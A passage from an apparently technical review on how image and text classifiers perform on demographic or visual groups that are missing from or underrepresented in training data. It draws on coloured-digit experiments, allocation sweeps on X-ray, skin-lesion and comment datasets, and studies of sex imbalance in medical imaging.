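Alloula and colleagues report 50% for all three quantities. They may have discarded some images to balance the groups, or the reported figures may be approximate. If they put the fives in the high group and did not rebalance the data, replacing all the low digits with high ones would also cut the share of even digits from 60% to 40%. Some of the lost accuracy could then come from the change in label proportions, though such a mild imbalance seems unlikely to cause most of a sharp drop.

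### Why digits matter and colours do not

A red 6 and a green 6 have the same outline, and a model needs only the outline to decide whether the digit is even. A rule based on outlines that works for green digits therefore works for red ones too, if the network detects outlines equally well in both colours.

Parity is different because even digits have no visual feature in common. A 6 looks no more like a 2 or a 4 than a 9 does. The network has to recognise each digit, or at least its typical strokes, and learn its label. Someone new to our numerals who had learned only the labels of 0 to 4 could not work out that 6 is even and 7 is odd.

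This can't be the whole explanation, because the base model had already learned the labels of all ten digits in both colours. Fine-tuning without the high digits must have damaged an ability the model already had, probably because digits share strokes, so the last layer can't change how it treats one digit without affecting others.

Closed loops are a plausible example. Among the digits from 0 to 4, only 0 and some people's 4s have loops, and both digits are even. Fine-tuning on these digits alone can therefore lead the last layer to treat a loop as a sign of an even digit. But a 9 also has a loop. Suppose that positive totals mean "even", and that the base model gives a typical 9 a total of −1, with +1 from the loop and −2 from everything else. If fine-tuning raises the weight on loops from 1 to 3 and changes nothing else, the total becomes +1 and the model classifies the 9 as even. If the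 fine-tuning data included some 9s, each such mistake would push the weight back down. The higher weight doesn't reduce accuracy on 6s and 8s, which have loops and are even, so a model can lose accuracy on a group without getting worse at every member of it.

Alloula and colleagues say the network generalises "zero-shot" to new colours, but only the last layer was trained without red and green. The network could perform poorly on a colour that was also missing from pre-training, because the weights that process it might keep their random starting values, like the colour weight in the earlier example with purple digits.

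### When colour predicts the digit

Colour can mislead a network when the training data link it to the label. In *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions*, Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021) trained networks to name the digit in an image, leaving one digit out of training for a separate test. They gave each of the other nine digits its own colour, which appeared in 80% of that digit's training images. In one version of the data, each of the remaining images used one of ten extra colours that were not tied to any digit. If threes were usually red, for example, the network saw threes in red and in the extra colours, but never a red seven.

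In the other version, the remaining 20% borrowed the colours of other digits, so some sevens were red. Ahmed and colleagues then tested both networks on digits in their usual colours, in colours that had never appeared in training, and in the colour of a different digit:

| Colours of the remaining 20% in training | Accuracy, usual colours | Accuracy, new colours | Accuracy, another digit's colour |
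|---|---|---|---|
| Extra colours | 99.6% | 53.3% | 38.7% |
| Other digits' colours | 98.7% | 85.1% | 97.6% |

A network that used only colour would score 0% in the last column, because the colour there always belongs to the wrong digit. One that used only shape should score nearly 100%. The first network's 38.7% therefore suggests that it had learned something about shape but usually relied on colour instead. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this, because the first network was almost perfect on digits in their usual colours, and slightly better than the second network.

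The difference is whether the rule "red means three" ever fails during training. It never fails in the first version, where the threes in odd colours teach the network that a three need not be red, but not that a red digit can be something other than a three. In the second version, the rule fails on every red seven, and each failure reduces the network's reliance on colour. The network needs few such examples. If the borrowed colours are spread evenly, each wrong colour accounts for only 2.5% of a digit's images, and a red digit is still a three 80% of the time.

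Even the second network was only 85.1% accurate on colours missing from training. It had learned to ignore the link between nine particular colours and nine digits, but not to ignore colour entirely.

The network trained with extra colours was also bad at detecting a digit left out of its training. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on the left-out digit in one of the familiar colours and checked whether its confidence fell. They measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve, which reaches 100% if every left-out digit gets a lower confidence than every familiar one. The first network scored 7.7% and the second 46.6%. Developers should not rely on low confidence to detect an unfamiliar group when its members share a superficial feature with a familiar one.

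### Correcting the shortcut without the missing combinations

Ahmed and colleagues also found ways to make the first version of the data work, with no red sevens in it. Their method has two steps:

1. They train an ordinary network for a short time, so that it picks up the shortcut. A second network then divides each digit's images into two sets, choosing the division on which the first network's shortcut is most exposed. For the threes, this roughly separates the red ones from the rest. Nobody has to label the colours, and on the digits the division was 97% accurate.
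2. They train the main network with an added penalty whenever its average prediction differs between the two sets of the same digit. If it is 99% sure of red threes but only 60% sure of the others, the penalty is large. The network can lower it by relying on shape, which both sets share.

With this penalty, accuracy on digits in another digit's colour rose from 38.7% to 98.5%, and accuracy on new colours rose from 53.3% to 98.6%. Accuracy in the usual colours fell by only about half a point. An alternative that encouraged class-conditional invariance directly, by matching the distributions of the representations within each digit, reached 97.9% and 97.2% on the same two tests. Simply giving less weight to the images in their usual colours reached 84.9% on the swapped colours. Three existing methods for making predictions robust across groups gained between two and nine points on the swapped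 colours when Ahmed and colleagues applied them to each digit separately instead of to all digits together.

These methods depend on the 20% of images in odd colours. The network learns that colour is dispensable by comparing red threes with other threes, which would be impossible if every three were red. The first step, dividing the images into sets, also gets harder with more realistic images. When Ahmed and colleagues pasted objects onto photographs of places, the division was only 80% accurate.

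### When a colour is missing for one label

The training set without purple fours is a harder case because all its fours are green, so they offer no comparison between colours. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment 30 times in *Addressing Attribute Bias with Adversarial Support-Matching*, and standard classifiers again did no better than chance on purple digits. A classifier that calls every purple digit a two gets the purple twos right and the purple fours wrong, so it scores 50% if twos and fours are equally common among the purple digits.

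One of the methods that failed was designed to improve performance on whichever colour has the higher training error. This does not help here because the purple digits in the training set are all twos and therefore easy to classify. A method that uses only the training data cannot measure the error on purple fours.

Hiding colour from the classifier doesn't solve the problem either, if the training set is the only guide. Suppose the green digits are half twos and half fours, and none of the purple digits are fours. By the limit that Parikh and colleagues use, a classifier that labels the same share of each colour as fours must have error rates for the two colours that add up to at least 0.5 on the training data. A representation that reveals nothing about colour must also lose information about the digit, because every four in the training set is green. Developers would prefer to give purple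 and green fours similar representations, but they have no purple fours to work with.

### Finding the missing group in unlabelled data

Kehrenberg and colleagues get the missing examples from a second set of images, which they call the deployment set. It contains every combination of digit and colour, but no labels for either. Unlabelled data are often much cheaper to collect than labelled data. A hospital, for instance, may have scans of a group of patients long before an expert has time to label them.

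Their method, adversarial support-matching, trains several networks together. An encoder splits each image into two codes, one meant for the digit and one for the colour. A decoder must reconstruct the image from both codes, which stops the encoder from discarding the digit. A third network, the discriminator, takes the digit codes of a small collection of images, called a bag, and is trained to predict whether the bag came from the training set or the deployment set. The encoder is trained to produce digit codes that make this prediction impossible.

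The method works because of the way Kehrenberg and colleagues fill the bags. A deployment bag contains the four combinations in equal numbers. A training bag contains as many twos as fours, with the twos divided equally between the colours and extra green fours in place of the missing purple ones:

| | Purple twos | Green twos | Purple fours | Green fours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training bag | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
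| Deployment bag | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The two bags look the same to the discriminator only if their digit codes have the same distribution. Purple twos and green twos make up the same share of each bag, so they cancel, as do half of the training bag's green fours. This leaves 25% green fours in the training bag and 25% purple fours in the other. The encoder must therefore give green and purple fours the same distribution of codes, so a classifier trained on the codes of labelled green fours also recognises purple fours.

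Kehrenberg and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If the encoder matches the two sets perfectly, then for any label with a missing group, the code contains no information about the group once the label is known. The training data could not provide this class-conditional invariance for those labels.

The two bags need the same proportion of each digit. If only a quarter of the deployment bag were fours, compared with half of the training bag, an encoder could make the bags look alike only by losing some of the distinction between twos and fours, as happens with marginal invariance when base rates differ. Since the deployment images have no labels, Kehrenberg and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to sort them into four groups. They draw equally from each group, so they don't need to know which is which.

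On the digits, clustering was 96% accurate on average. With clustering, the method kept accuracy above 95% on whichever colour had the lower accuracy. Without any balancing, the method still usually beat the standard classifiers, but it did worse in one run.

Good clusters are harder to find in photographs. Kehrenberg and colleagues trained models to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, each time leaving one of the four combinations of sex and expression out of the training data. Clustering placed only about 60% of the missing group correctly, and using it to balance the bags often gave worse results than drawing images at random. When they balanced the bags using the true labels, the method performed nearly as well as one given all the labels in the deployment set.

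They also tried to predict employment from Florida census survey data, using a training set that included no employed people with a declared disability. Their method had a higher median accuracy on the worst-served group than a method that retrained its last layer on labelled deployment data. But they balanced the bags only with the true labels, which developers would not normally have. The result therefore shows that matching can work for a demographic group, but it doesn't show that developers could already do it from unlabelled records.

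### From digits to people

The experiment by Ahmed and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of cause. They changed only the colours of a fifth of the training images, so that change must account for the rise from 38.7% to 97.6%. With real patients, a missing combination of group and label usually comes with other differences, such as a different hospital or scanner, and it is hard to tell which of them worsened performance.

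The odd-or-even experiment supports a narrower causal claim. Red and green digits differ only in colour, so the flat curves show that this network did not need both colours during fine-tuning. Low and high digits, however, inevitably differ in many ways, and the experiment compares only two attributes. Alloula and colleagues also did not vary the separation here while keeping the task the same, so separation may cause the sensitivity, or both may arise because parity depends on the digit.

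The experiments with coloured digits also cannot show whether sex, age or ethnicity behaves like colour or like digit identity. That depends on the task as well as the attribute. If the task were to distinguish red images from green ones, colour would be the label, and a model fine-tuned only on low digits should generalise well to high ones.

The same may be true of skin type. Inflammation often looks red on pale skin but purple or brown on dark skin, so a model that detects it may have to learn how it looks on each. A model that measures a mole's width may only need to find its edge, although lower contrast could make that harder. Most demographic attributes probably fall between these two extremes. They may also act as shortcuts if a disease is much more common in one group's training data than in another's.

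## Varying a group's share from none to all in real datasets

Researchers can't change a patient's sex, age or ethnicity the way they can recolour a digit. To find out whether these attributes behave more like a digit's colour or more like its identity, they vary each group's share of the training data in a real dataset and test the model on that group. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic attempt, using five datasets.

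### A power law for each group

They described a group's loss as the sum of three terms:

loss = σ²/*m*ᵖ + τ²/*n*ʳ + δ

*m* is the number of training examples from the group, and *n* is the number from all groups. The first term shrinks as *m* grows, and the second shrinks as *n* grows. The constant δ is the loss that would remain no matter how much data the developers collected. Each group has its own values of σ, *p*, τ, *r* and δ. If σ is zero, an example from the group reduces the group's loss no more than an example from anyone else.

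The formula implies that the best mix is often neither equal shares nor the population shares. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the population, both groups follow the same curve, and *p* is 1. For a training set of fixed size, the part of the average loss that depends on the mix is proportional to 0.1/*s* + 0.9/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the smaller group's share of the training data. This sum is 2.0 at a share of 10%, 1.6 at 25% and 2.0 again at 50%. Raising the share above 10% helps at first because a group's first examples reduce its loss the most. Going from 25% to 50%, however, adds more to the average loss through the larger group than it removes through the smaller one. Rolf and colleagues also found in their experiments that the best allocation varied between datasets and was not always balanced.

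The formula does not work for a group with no examples. Unless σ is zero, the first term grows without limit as *m* approaches zero, so the predicted loss is infinite. Real models do badly on some unseen groups, but their loss is finite.

The parameters are also hard to estimate precisely. Rolf and colleagues reported large uncertainties, and their forecasts of the best allocation for a larger dataset, based on small pilot samples, had wide ranges. Alloula and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted the formula to chest X-rays, varying the total number of images as well as the mix. For one sex, they estimated σ at 278 with a standard deviation of 647, and τ at about 3,000 with a standard deviation of nearly 14,000. Three of the four exponents for the two sexes were exactly 2.000, probably because they had reached a limit in the fitting procedure.

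These odd-looking values make the first term negligible. With σ = 278 and *p* = 2, it is only 0.0008 at 10,000 images. Many other pairs of σ and *p* also make it negligible there, and the data aren't enough to choose between them. δ is also poorly determined. For side-view X-rays, the fitted δ was 0.0, give or take 1.4, and most of the loss was assigned to a second term with an exponent of 0.225. That term falls only from 0.29 to 0.25 when the training set doubles from 10,000 images to 20,000, so over that range it is nearly constant, like δ. The fit therefore doesn't show how much of the loss more data would eventually remove.

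Alloula and colleagues chose to fit straight lines, which need two parameters instead of five and gave stable results. A line misses some of the bend near 0% and 100%, but it shows whether a group's performance depends on its share.

### Sweeps on X-rays, skin lesions and comments

Alloula and colleagues applied their eleven allocations to three real datasets: MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays), HAM10000 (close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions), and Civil Comments (readers' online comments).

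| | MIMIC-CXR | HAM10000 | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect fluid around the lungs | Tell malignant lesions from benign ones | Detect toxic comments |
| Network | DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | BERT (transformer) |
| Examples for the base model | 33,237 | 2,000 | 17,920 |
| Examples per fine-tuning set | 22,353 | 3,184 | 24,000 |
| Test examples | 26,590 | 1,000 | 12,243 |

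Both image networks were pretrained to classify everyday photographs, and BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Alloula and colleagues did nine runs for each allocation, as with the digits. They set the size of the fine-tuning sets by the smallest subgroup, since a set with an allocation of 100% has to come entirely from a single subgroup.

The table below gives the slopes for balanced accuracy, averaged over the two sides of each split. A slope of 0.034 means that accuracy on a group rises by about 3.4 percentage points as its share goes from none to all.

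| Dataset | Split | Full fine-tuning | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | X-ray view (frontal or side) | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| | Patient lying or upright | 0.013 | −0.002 |
| | Support devices present or absent | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| | Age | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| | Gender | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| | Race | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| | Random | 0.000 | 0.001 |
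| HAM10000 | Source dataset | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| | Location on the body | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| | Age | 0.049 | −0.011 |
| | Random | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Civil Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| | Mentions race | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| | Mentions religion | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| | Mentions gender | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| | Before or after 2017 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| | Random | 0.008 | −0.001 |

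The true slope for the random splits is zero, so their measured slopes show how much can arise by chance. The measured slope is zero in the X-rays but about 0.01 above or below zero in the other two datasets, so slopes of that size mean little there. The slope for the year of a comment, 0.013, is hardly distinguishable from chance.

Leaving a demographic group out of fine-tuning has little effect on the X-rays but a larger one on other datasets, including other medical images. On the X-rays, fully fine-tuning a model without any images of one sex lowers its score on that sex by about 0.4 points. The effects of insurance, language and marital status, which the table leaves out, are smaller still. Other teams have trained medical models on a single sex and found some similar cases. On skin lesions, however, the model's score on a group drops by nearly 6 points when that group is one sex and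 by about 5 when it is an age group. The model for online comments scores more than 9 points lower on comments that mention sexual orientation when it is fine-tuned without any.

The amount of data may partly explain why the skin lesions are so different. About a sixth of the lesions are malignant, so each fine-tuning set has only around 500 malignant examples, compared with roughly 5,000 positive X-rays. When Alloula and colleagues repeated the X-ray experiments with smaller fine-tuning sets, sensitivity to allocation increased only slightly, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation.

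The comments differ from the earlier cases because the attribute is part of the model's input. A word for a sexual orientation can be a neutral description in one comment and an insult in another, and a model needs examples of both uses to tell them apart.

### What changes when the representation can change

Sensitivity is much lower when only the last layer is fine-tuned. The slope falls from 0.034 to 0.001 for X-ray view and from 0.094 to zero for sexual orientation. The base models had already been trained on every group, and last-layer fine-tuning leaves their representations unchanged. Full fine-tuning without side-view X-rays can alter features that the model needs only for side views, and nothing in the data counteracts this.

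Alloula and colleagues also trained models once, from scratch, at each allocation, so a group with a 0% allocation was absent from all training on the task. Loss slopes were about ten times as steep as with last-layer fine-tuning. This setup is their closest approximation to a group that is entirely new to a model, and the steeper slopes suggest that much of the good zero-shot performance in the right-hand column depends on earlier exposure.

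This is an argument for leaving most of the network unchanged when a developer has a network trained on a broad population and a narrow set of new data. It isn't conclusive, because full fine-tuning may raise accuracy for everyone by more than it lowers accuracy for the missing group.

### Estimating how far apart two groups are

Alloula and colleagues estimated latent separation from the base model, before fine-tuning it. The procedure works as follows:

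1. They run the test examples through the network and record each one's representation.
2. They compress the representations by principal component analysis, which replaces the original numbers with a smaller set of weighted sums, chosen to preserve as much of the variation as possible. They keep enough of these components to account for at least 70% of the variation, which takes between 2 and 81 of them.
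3. For each label and each component, they sort the examples from each group into a histogram with 50 bins. The distance between the groups is half the sum of the differences between the bars.
4. They average the distances over the components and the labels.

Suppose there are three bins instead of 50, containing 50%, 30% and 20% of ill women and 40%, 30% and 30% of ill men. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 points, so the distance is 0.10.

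The average gives every component the same weight, whether or not the classifier uses it. Two groups that differ only in image background, for example, could have a large distance between them that has no bearing on the diagnosis. Alloula and colleagues compared their measure with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one histogram would have to shift to match the other, and the Fréchet distance, which compares the groups' averages and spreads. All three measures ranked the groups similarly, and the number of components made little difference.

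Groups defined by an attribute of the image were generally more separated than groups defined by an attribute of the patient. Those defined by the view of an X-ray or the source of a skin photograph were among the most separated. This makes sense for X-ray views, since fluid around the lungs looks different from the side, and a model that handles both views has to represent them differently.

### How well separation tracks sensitivity

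In all three datasets, groups that were further apart had steeper loss slopes. Alloula and colleagues report that this correlation was statistically significant for last-layer fine-tuning, and equally significant for full fine-tuning and training from scratch. They also found that the zero-shot gap in AUROC grew with the distance between groups.

The relationship has at least one clear exception. Skin lesions on the extremities and the trunk were about as far apart in the representation as two random groups, yet under full fine-tuning, leaving out all the lesions on one of these parts of the body did considerable harm. Location had the second steepest slope in that dataset, at 0.082, compared with −0.010 for a random split. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it assumes a fixed representation. The distances for skin lesions are also unreliable because there are only 1,000 test images,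 which is a reason for caution about both the exception and the correlation in this dataset.

Each correlation rests on few points, with 11 attributes for the X-rays, 6 for the comments and 5 for the skin lesions, counting the random splits. With five points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and one unusual attribute can produce or remove a correlation. The points are also not independent. Hospitals use portable scanners mainly for patients too ill to stand, who are also more likely to have tubes and wires, so several X-ray attributes partly identify the same patients. The 11 X-ray points behave more like two clusters, one of imaging attributes and one of demographic attributes, and the correlation largely compares the two.

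### Rival explanations

Alloula and colleagues found that none of three factors consistently predicted a group's sensitivity across the datasets: being rare in pre-training, poor performance by the base model on the group, and one label being much rarer than the other. Developers often assume that a group with any of these will benefit from more data. Some groups that made up less than a fifth of the base model's training data gained nothing from a larger share of the fine-tuning data.

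Within a single dataset, however, a rival can do very well. In Civil Comments, two of the three correlate strongly with sensitivity, with coefficients of 0.93 and −0.95. The most sensitive comments there happen to be unusual in several ways at once:

| Comments that mention | Share of all comments | Share that are toxic | Loss slope, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 3% | 26% | −0.243 |
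| Race | 9% | 26% | −0.146 |
| Religion | 16% | 13% | −0.048 |
| Gender | 20% | 15% | −0.034 |

This dataset has too few attributes to show on its own whether separation, rarity or the share of toxic comments is responsible. The evidence for separation is that it is the only one of these factors that correlates with sensitivity in all three datasets.

The theorem assumes that the base rate, the share of positive labels, stays the same as the mix changes. That holds, at least approximately, for only 10 of the 25 splits (including those of the digits) that Alloula and colleagues studied. When they replace ordinary comments with comments that mention sexual orientation, the share of toxic comments in the fine-tuning data rises from 11% to 26%. A model tuned on the ordinary comments will therefore tend to underestimate the probability that comments mentioning sexual orientation are toxic, which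 increases its loss on them even if it ranks them well.

The results for last-layer fine-tuning look much like this. For sexual orientation, the loss slope is −0.026, but the slope for balanced accuracy is zero and the slope for AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, is 0.002. Race has the same pattern. If a model simply predicted the base rate for every comment, using 11% when the true figure is 26% would raise the loss by about 0.09. The wrong base rate may therefore be enough to explain a change of 0.03 in a better model.

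The problem also appears in the X-ray data. Across its eleven attributes, the difference in base rate between the two sides of a split correlates with the size of the loss slope, at about 0.81 under last-layer fine-tuning and about 0.65 under full fine-tuning. Alloula and colleagues tested the different question of whether label imbalance *within* a group predicts sensitivity.

Base rates don't explain everything, because balanced accuracy and AUROC also change under full fine-tuning, with slopes of 0.129 and 0.077 for the source of the skin images. Where a lesion is on the body also matters a good deal, although the two locations have almost the same share of malignant lesions. The loss slopes, which the main correlations are based on, probably combine an effect that is easy to correct by adjusting the model's risk estimates with one that requires data from the missing group.

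### Models trained on a million X-rays

Many developers add a classifier to a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of data, instead of training a base model on their own task. Alloula and colleagues tested their idea on two foundation models for chest X-rays: CheXagent, which was trained on images paired with text, and RAD-DINO, which was trained on images alone. Each was trained on more than a million images.

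Alloula and colleagues passed MIMIC-CXR images through each model and trained a single classifying layer on 16,000 of the resulting representations, with three runs per allocation. They first measured the distances between groups to predict which attributes would matter. In both models, groups differing in imaging attributes were the furthest apart, followed by those differing in age, gender and ethnicity. The demographic groups were further apart in these models than in the network they had trained specifically to detect fluid, perhaps because a general model keeps information that a specialised one can drop.

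The results matched the predictions. Compared with fine-tuning on a single group, fine-tuning on an equal split of two groups raised the average of the two groups' accuracies by more than 2 points in CheXagent and more than 3 in RAD-DINO when the groups differed in X-ray view or scanner type. Balancing sex or race had little effect. Across all the attributes, the correlation between separation and sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.95.

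They then fine-tuned CheXagent with low-rank adapters, which change the representation a little. Balancing the view gained about 3 points, while balancing sex gained nothing. The correlation was 0.78, even though they had measured the distances before any tuning. This is the most practical of their tests, since low-rank adapters are a common way to adapt large models.

The gain of 2 or 3 points comes from raising a group's share from none to half. Most developers start with a less extreme split, such as 20% of one view and 80% of the other, so they would gain less from balancing their data. A radiologist might also have guessed the order of the attributes without measuring anything, because the views look different, while fluid looks mostly the same in men and women. A more demanding test would use attributes whose order by distance differs from the order common sense would suggest.

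### Using separation as a forecast

A developer deciding whether to collect more data from a group could, in principle, measure the group's separation first and collect the data only if the separation is large. Alloula and colleagues propose using separation this way to prioritise some attributes over others. They advise against using their results to set precise targets, such as 40% women and 60% men, because confounding and noise would make those targets unreliable.

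To calculate the distance, the developer needs labelled examples from the missing group. The test set supplied them in these experiments, but a hospital would need its own labelled X-rays from that group, and if it had plenty, it might simply want to train on them.

Small samples also bias the distance upwards, as with the red and green digits. If two groups have identical distributions, spread evenly over *b* bins, and the samples contain *m*₁ and *m*₂ examples, chance alone produces a distance of roughly

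√( *b*/2π × (1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂) )

Suppose a hospital has 200 labelled X-rays from the missing group, 44 of them positive, and many thousands from everyone else. With 50 bins, the expected distance among the positives is about 0.43 even if the groups are identical. To reduce that to 0.05, the hospital would need about 3,200 positive X-rays from the missing group. It would need only 200 to measure directly the share of positives a model misses, with a standard error of around 3 percentage points. Using fewer bins would reduce the bias in the distance, but might hide real differences.

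The bias also makes rare groups look more separated than common ones. About 370 of the comments in the test set should mention sexual orientation, and about 95 of those should be toxic. Even if the network represented these comments exactly like the others, the formula would give a distance of about 0.24, averaged over the two labels, compared with about 0.10 for a split into random halves. Both figures would be lower if the examples fell into fewer bins. Some of the correlation between separation and sensitivity in Civil Comments could therefore come from rarity. The random splits that Alloula and colleagues used as controls don't test for this, because they divide the data into roughly equal parts. A better control would be to measure the distance for a random group of the same size as the rare one and subtract it from the rare group's distance.

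Almost all of the tests also used models whose pre-training data included the group. The foundation models' million pre-training images surely included both sexes, all age groups and every common view. Even when Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, they measured separation in a different model trained on the natural mix of groups. Developers would have no such model to examine if a group were missing from all the available data. These experiments do not test whether separation predicts anything when the network has never been trained on the group.

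A small distance is therefore decent evidence that a group's share of the fine-tuning data won't matter much, provided that the sample is large, the base model was pretrained on data that included the group, and most of the network stays fixed during fine-tuning. A large distance is weaker evidence that the share will matter.

### Where the lines between groups fall

The slope can be flat for non-white patients, the coarse group that Alloula and colleagues warn about, but steep for a smaller group within it. Suppose one ethnic group makes up 5% of non-white patients, and a model fine-tuned only on white patients is 20 points less accurate for that group but no worse for anyone else. Average accuracy for non-white patients falls by only 1 point. Accuracy for white patients hasn't changed, so averaging the two gives a slope of about 0.005. The measured slope for race in the X-rays was −0.003,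 with a standard deviation of 0.002 across runs, so a 20-point loss is unlikely for a group of this size but would be hard to detect for a group half as large.

Separation has the same weakness. If the network represented this 5% completely differently from everyone else and the remaining 95% exactly like white patients, the true distance between white and non-white patients would be 0.05.

Such differences within broad categories do occur. Movva and colleagues (2023) found that the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them (cited in Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*).

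The same paper tests what happens when developers try to correct a bias but choose the wrong groups. It starts from a real chest X-ray model that did better for one sex than for the other. Balancing the sexes in the training data did not help, because the model used chest drains and wires as signs of disease, and these were not equally common in men and women. Once researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

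Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with this structure. In the X-ray dataset, the task was again to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading sign was a pacemaker. In the training data, the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of images from one sex and 80% from the other. In the test data, pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis. The other three datasets used digits, celebrity photographs and online comments, each with its own misleading attribute and pair of groups.

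They then applied two standard corrections. One draws equally from every group during training, and the other gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Averaged over both methods and all four datasets, the accuracy on the worse-off of the two groups depended heavily on how they had divided the training data:

| Groups used for the correction (X-ray version) | Accuracy, worse-off group | Gap between the two groups |
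|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and diagnosis | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex, pacemaker and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Dividing the data by sex, the attribute on which the model was visibly unfair, did slightly more harm than good. In the X-ray version, the training data already contained equal numbers of men and women, and the pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 87.5% of images overall. Sampling equally by sex therefore leaves that figure unchanged. Sampling equally from the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis lowers it to 50%, so the pacemaker is no longer a useful clue.

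An allocation sweep over men and women in such a dataset could mislead in either direction. It might show little effect, because the model lacks images with a pacemaker but not the diagnosis, or the reverse. Or it might show that adding images from the sex in which the two are less strongly linked helps, when other images with only one of the two would help just as much. Developers could learn little from either result about whether disease looks different in men and women.

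Using finer groups does not seem to harm these corrections. Splitting the groups further at random made no significant difference, and neither did replacing "mentions gender" with separate groups for comments that mention men and comments that mention another gender. Mistakes in assigning examples to groups also mattered little until they exceeded about 10%, and even then both corrections did better than no correction. Developers who are unsure where the important differences lie can therefore divide the data more finely than usual, as long as they have recorded the attributes needed to do so.

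## Medical models trained on one sex, age band or skin type

Most medical researchers who study missing groups use a simpler design than an allocation sweep. For example, they train one model only on men and another only on women, then test both on each sex. This measures the zero-shot gap directly if the training sets are the same size and differ only in sex, but in practice they often differ in other ways.

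### Sex and age in chest X-rays

Much of this work follows an experiment by Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), reported in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases in the NIH dataset, which contains 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. They drew 20 random splits of the data, giving men and women the same number of cases of each disease. For every split, they trained one network on men only, one on women only, and others on mixtures of the two. The single-sex networks consistently had a lower AUROC on the sex missing from their training data. The result held for two other network designs and for CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 X-rays.

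On average, a network did significantly worse on a sex that made up 25% of its training data than on one that made up 50%. Raising the share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference. A balanced training set therefore worked about as well for each sex as a set containing only that sex, and Larrazabal and colleagues urged regulators to recommend gender balance.

The article shows these scores only as box plots, so there is no exact figure for the gap. A later paper, *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues, 2022), describes the drop as not large. Statistical significance indicates little about its size, because 20 splits of the same patients are not independent and can make a small drop look very certain.

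More recent results suggest the gap can be very small. In the MIMIC sweep by Alloula and colleagues, leaving out one sex lowered performance by about 0.4 points. Their networks had already learned the task from X-rays of both sexes, whereas Larrazabal and colleagues' networks had only been pre-trained on everyday photographs. The 2020 result is therefore a better guide to what happens when a network has never been trained on X-rays of one sex.

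Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues found that sex had almost no effect on COVID-19 screening, but their design could easily have hidden an effect. They varied the share of men among 700 COVID images from 0% to 100% and kept the 700 comparison images half male and half female. When all the COVID patients were male, every woman in the training data was a negative example. Accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.9% throughout, but they did not report it separately for men and women. The COVID images also came from one hospital group and the comparison images from a different dataset, so a network could score this well by recognising the source.

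Age had a small but more consistent effect. Networks trained on a single age band were most accurate for patients close to that age, although accuracy mostly stayed above 90%. The age-band training sets ranged from 58 COVID images for some of the oldest patients to 1,496 for those in their sixties.

### A disparity that changing the training mix does not remove

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment of Larrazabal and colleagues with tighter controls. They used only one image per patient, because some patients in the NIH dataset have as many as 184 X-rays and a few people could dominate training. Where possible, they chose an image that showed the disease. They trained a separate network for each disease on sets of equal size that were 0%, 50% or 100% female, and tested them on equal numbers of men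 and women. They did this for ten random splits of both NIH and CheXpert.

The mix of men and women in the training data mattered a good deal for some diseases and little for others. For pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung, the networks did better on men in NIH and on women in CheXpert, whatever the training mix. In NIH, this was true even of networks trained only on women.

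Such a disparity can persist even if the zero-shot gap is tiny. The zero-shot gaps for the two sexes add up to the change in the disparity when a network trained only on men is replaced by one trained only on women. If men lead by 0.06 with the first network and by 0.04 with the second, the two gaps add up to only 0.02. Weng and colleagues' main finding, that imbalance is not the only cause of disparities, is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that imbalance does some harm.

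Some researchers had suspected that breast tissue causes the disparity by leaving the lungs underexposed in women's X-rays. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping the lower two fifths of every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap between them remained. The opposite patterns in NIH and CheXpert also count against an anatomical explanation, since anatomy should have a similar effect in both.

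When pneumothorax networks trained on each dataset were also tested on images from the other, large performance gaps between men and women appeared only on NIH test images, whichever dataset the network had been trained on. This suggests that most of the disparity comes from the NIH images or their labels rather than from what a network learns in training.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers a likely explanation, the chest-drain shortcut described earlier. Doctors insert these tubes to let the air out, and the tubes are not equally common in men and women with a pneumothorax. Training only on women does not remove the shortcut, because a drain is a useful clue in women too.

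### Skin lesions in men and women

Sex seems to matter more for skin lesions. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant from benign lesions, using images from ISIC, a large public archive. They made seven training mixes, from all male to all female, each with about 4,400 lesions, including those used for validation. Half of the lesions in each mix were malignant, no patient appeared twice, and the balance of patients above and below 60 was the same for both sexes. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

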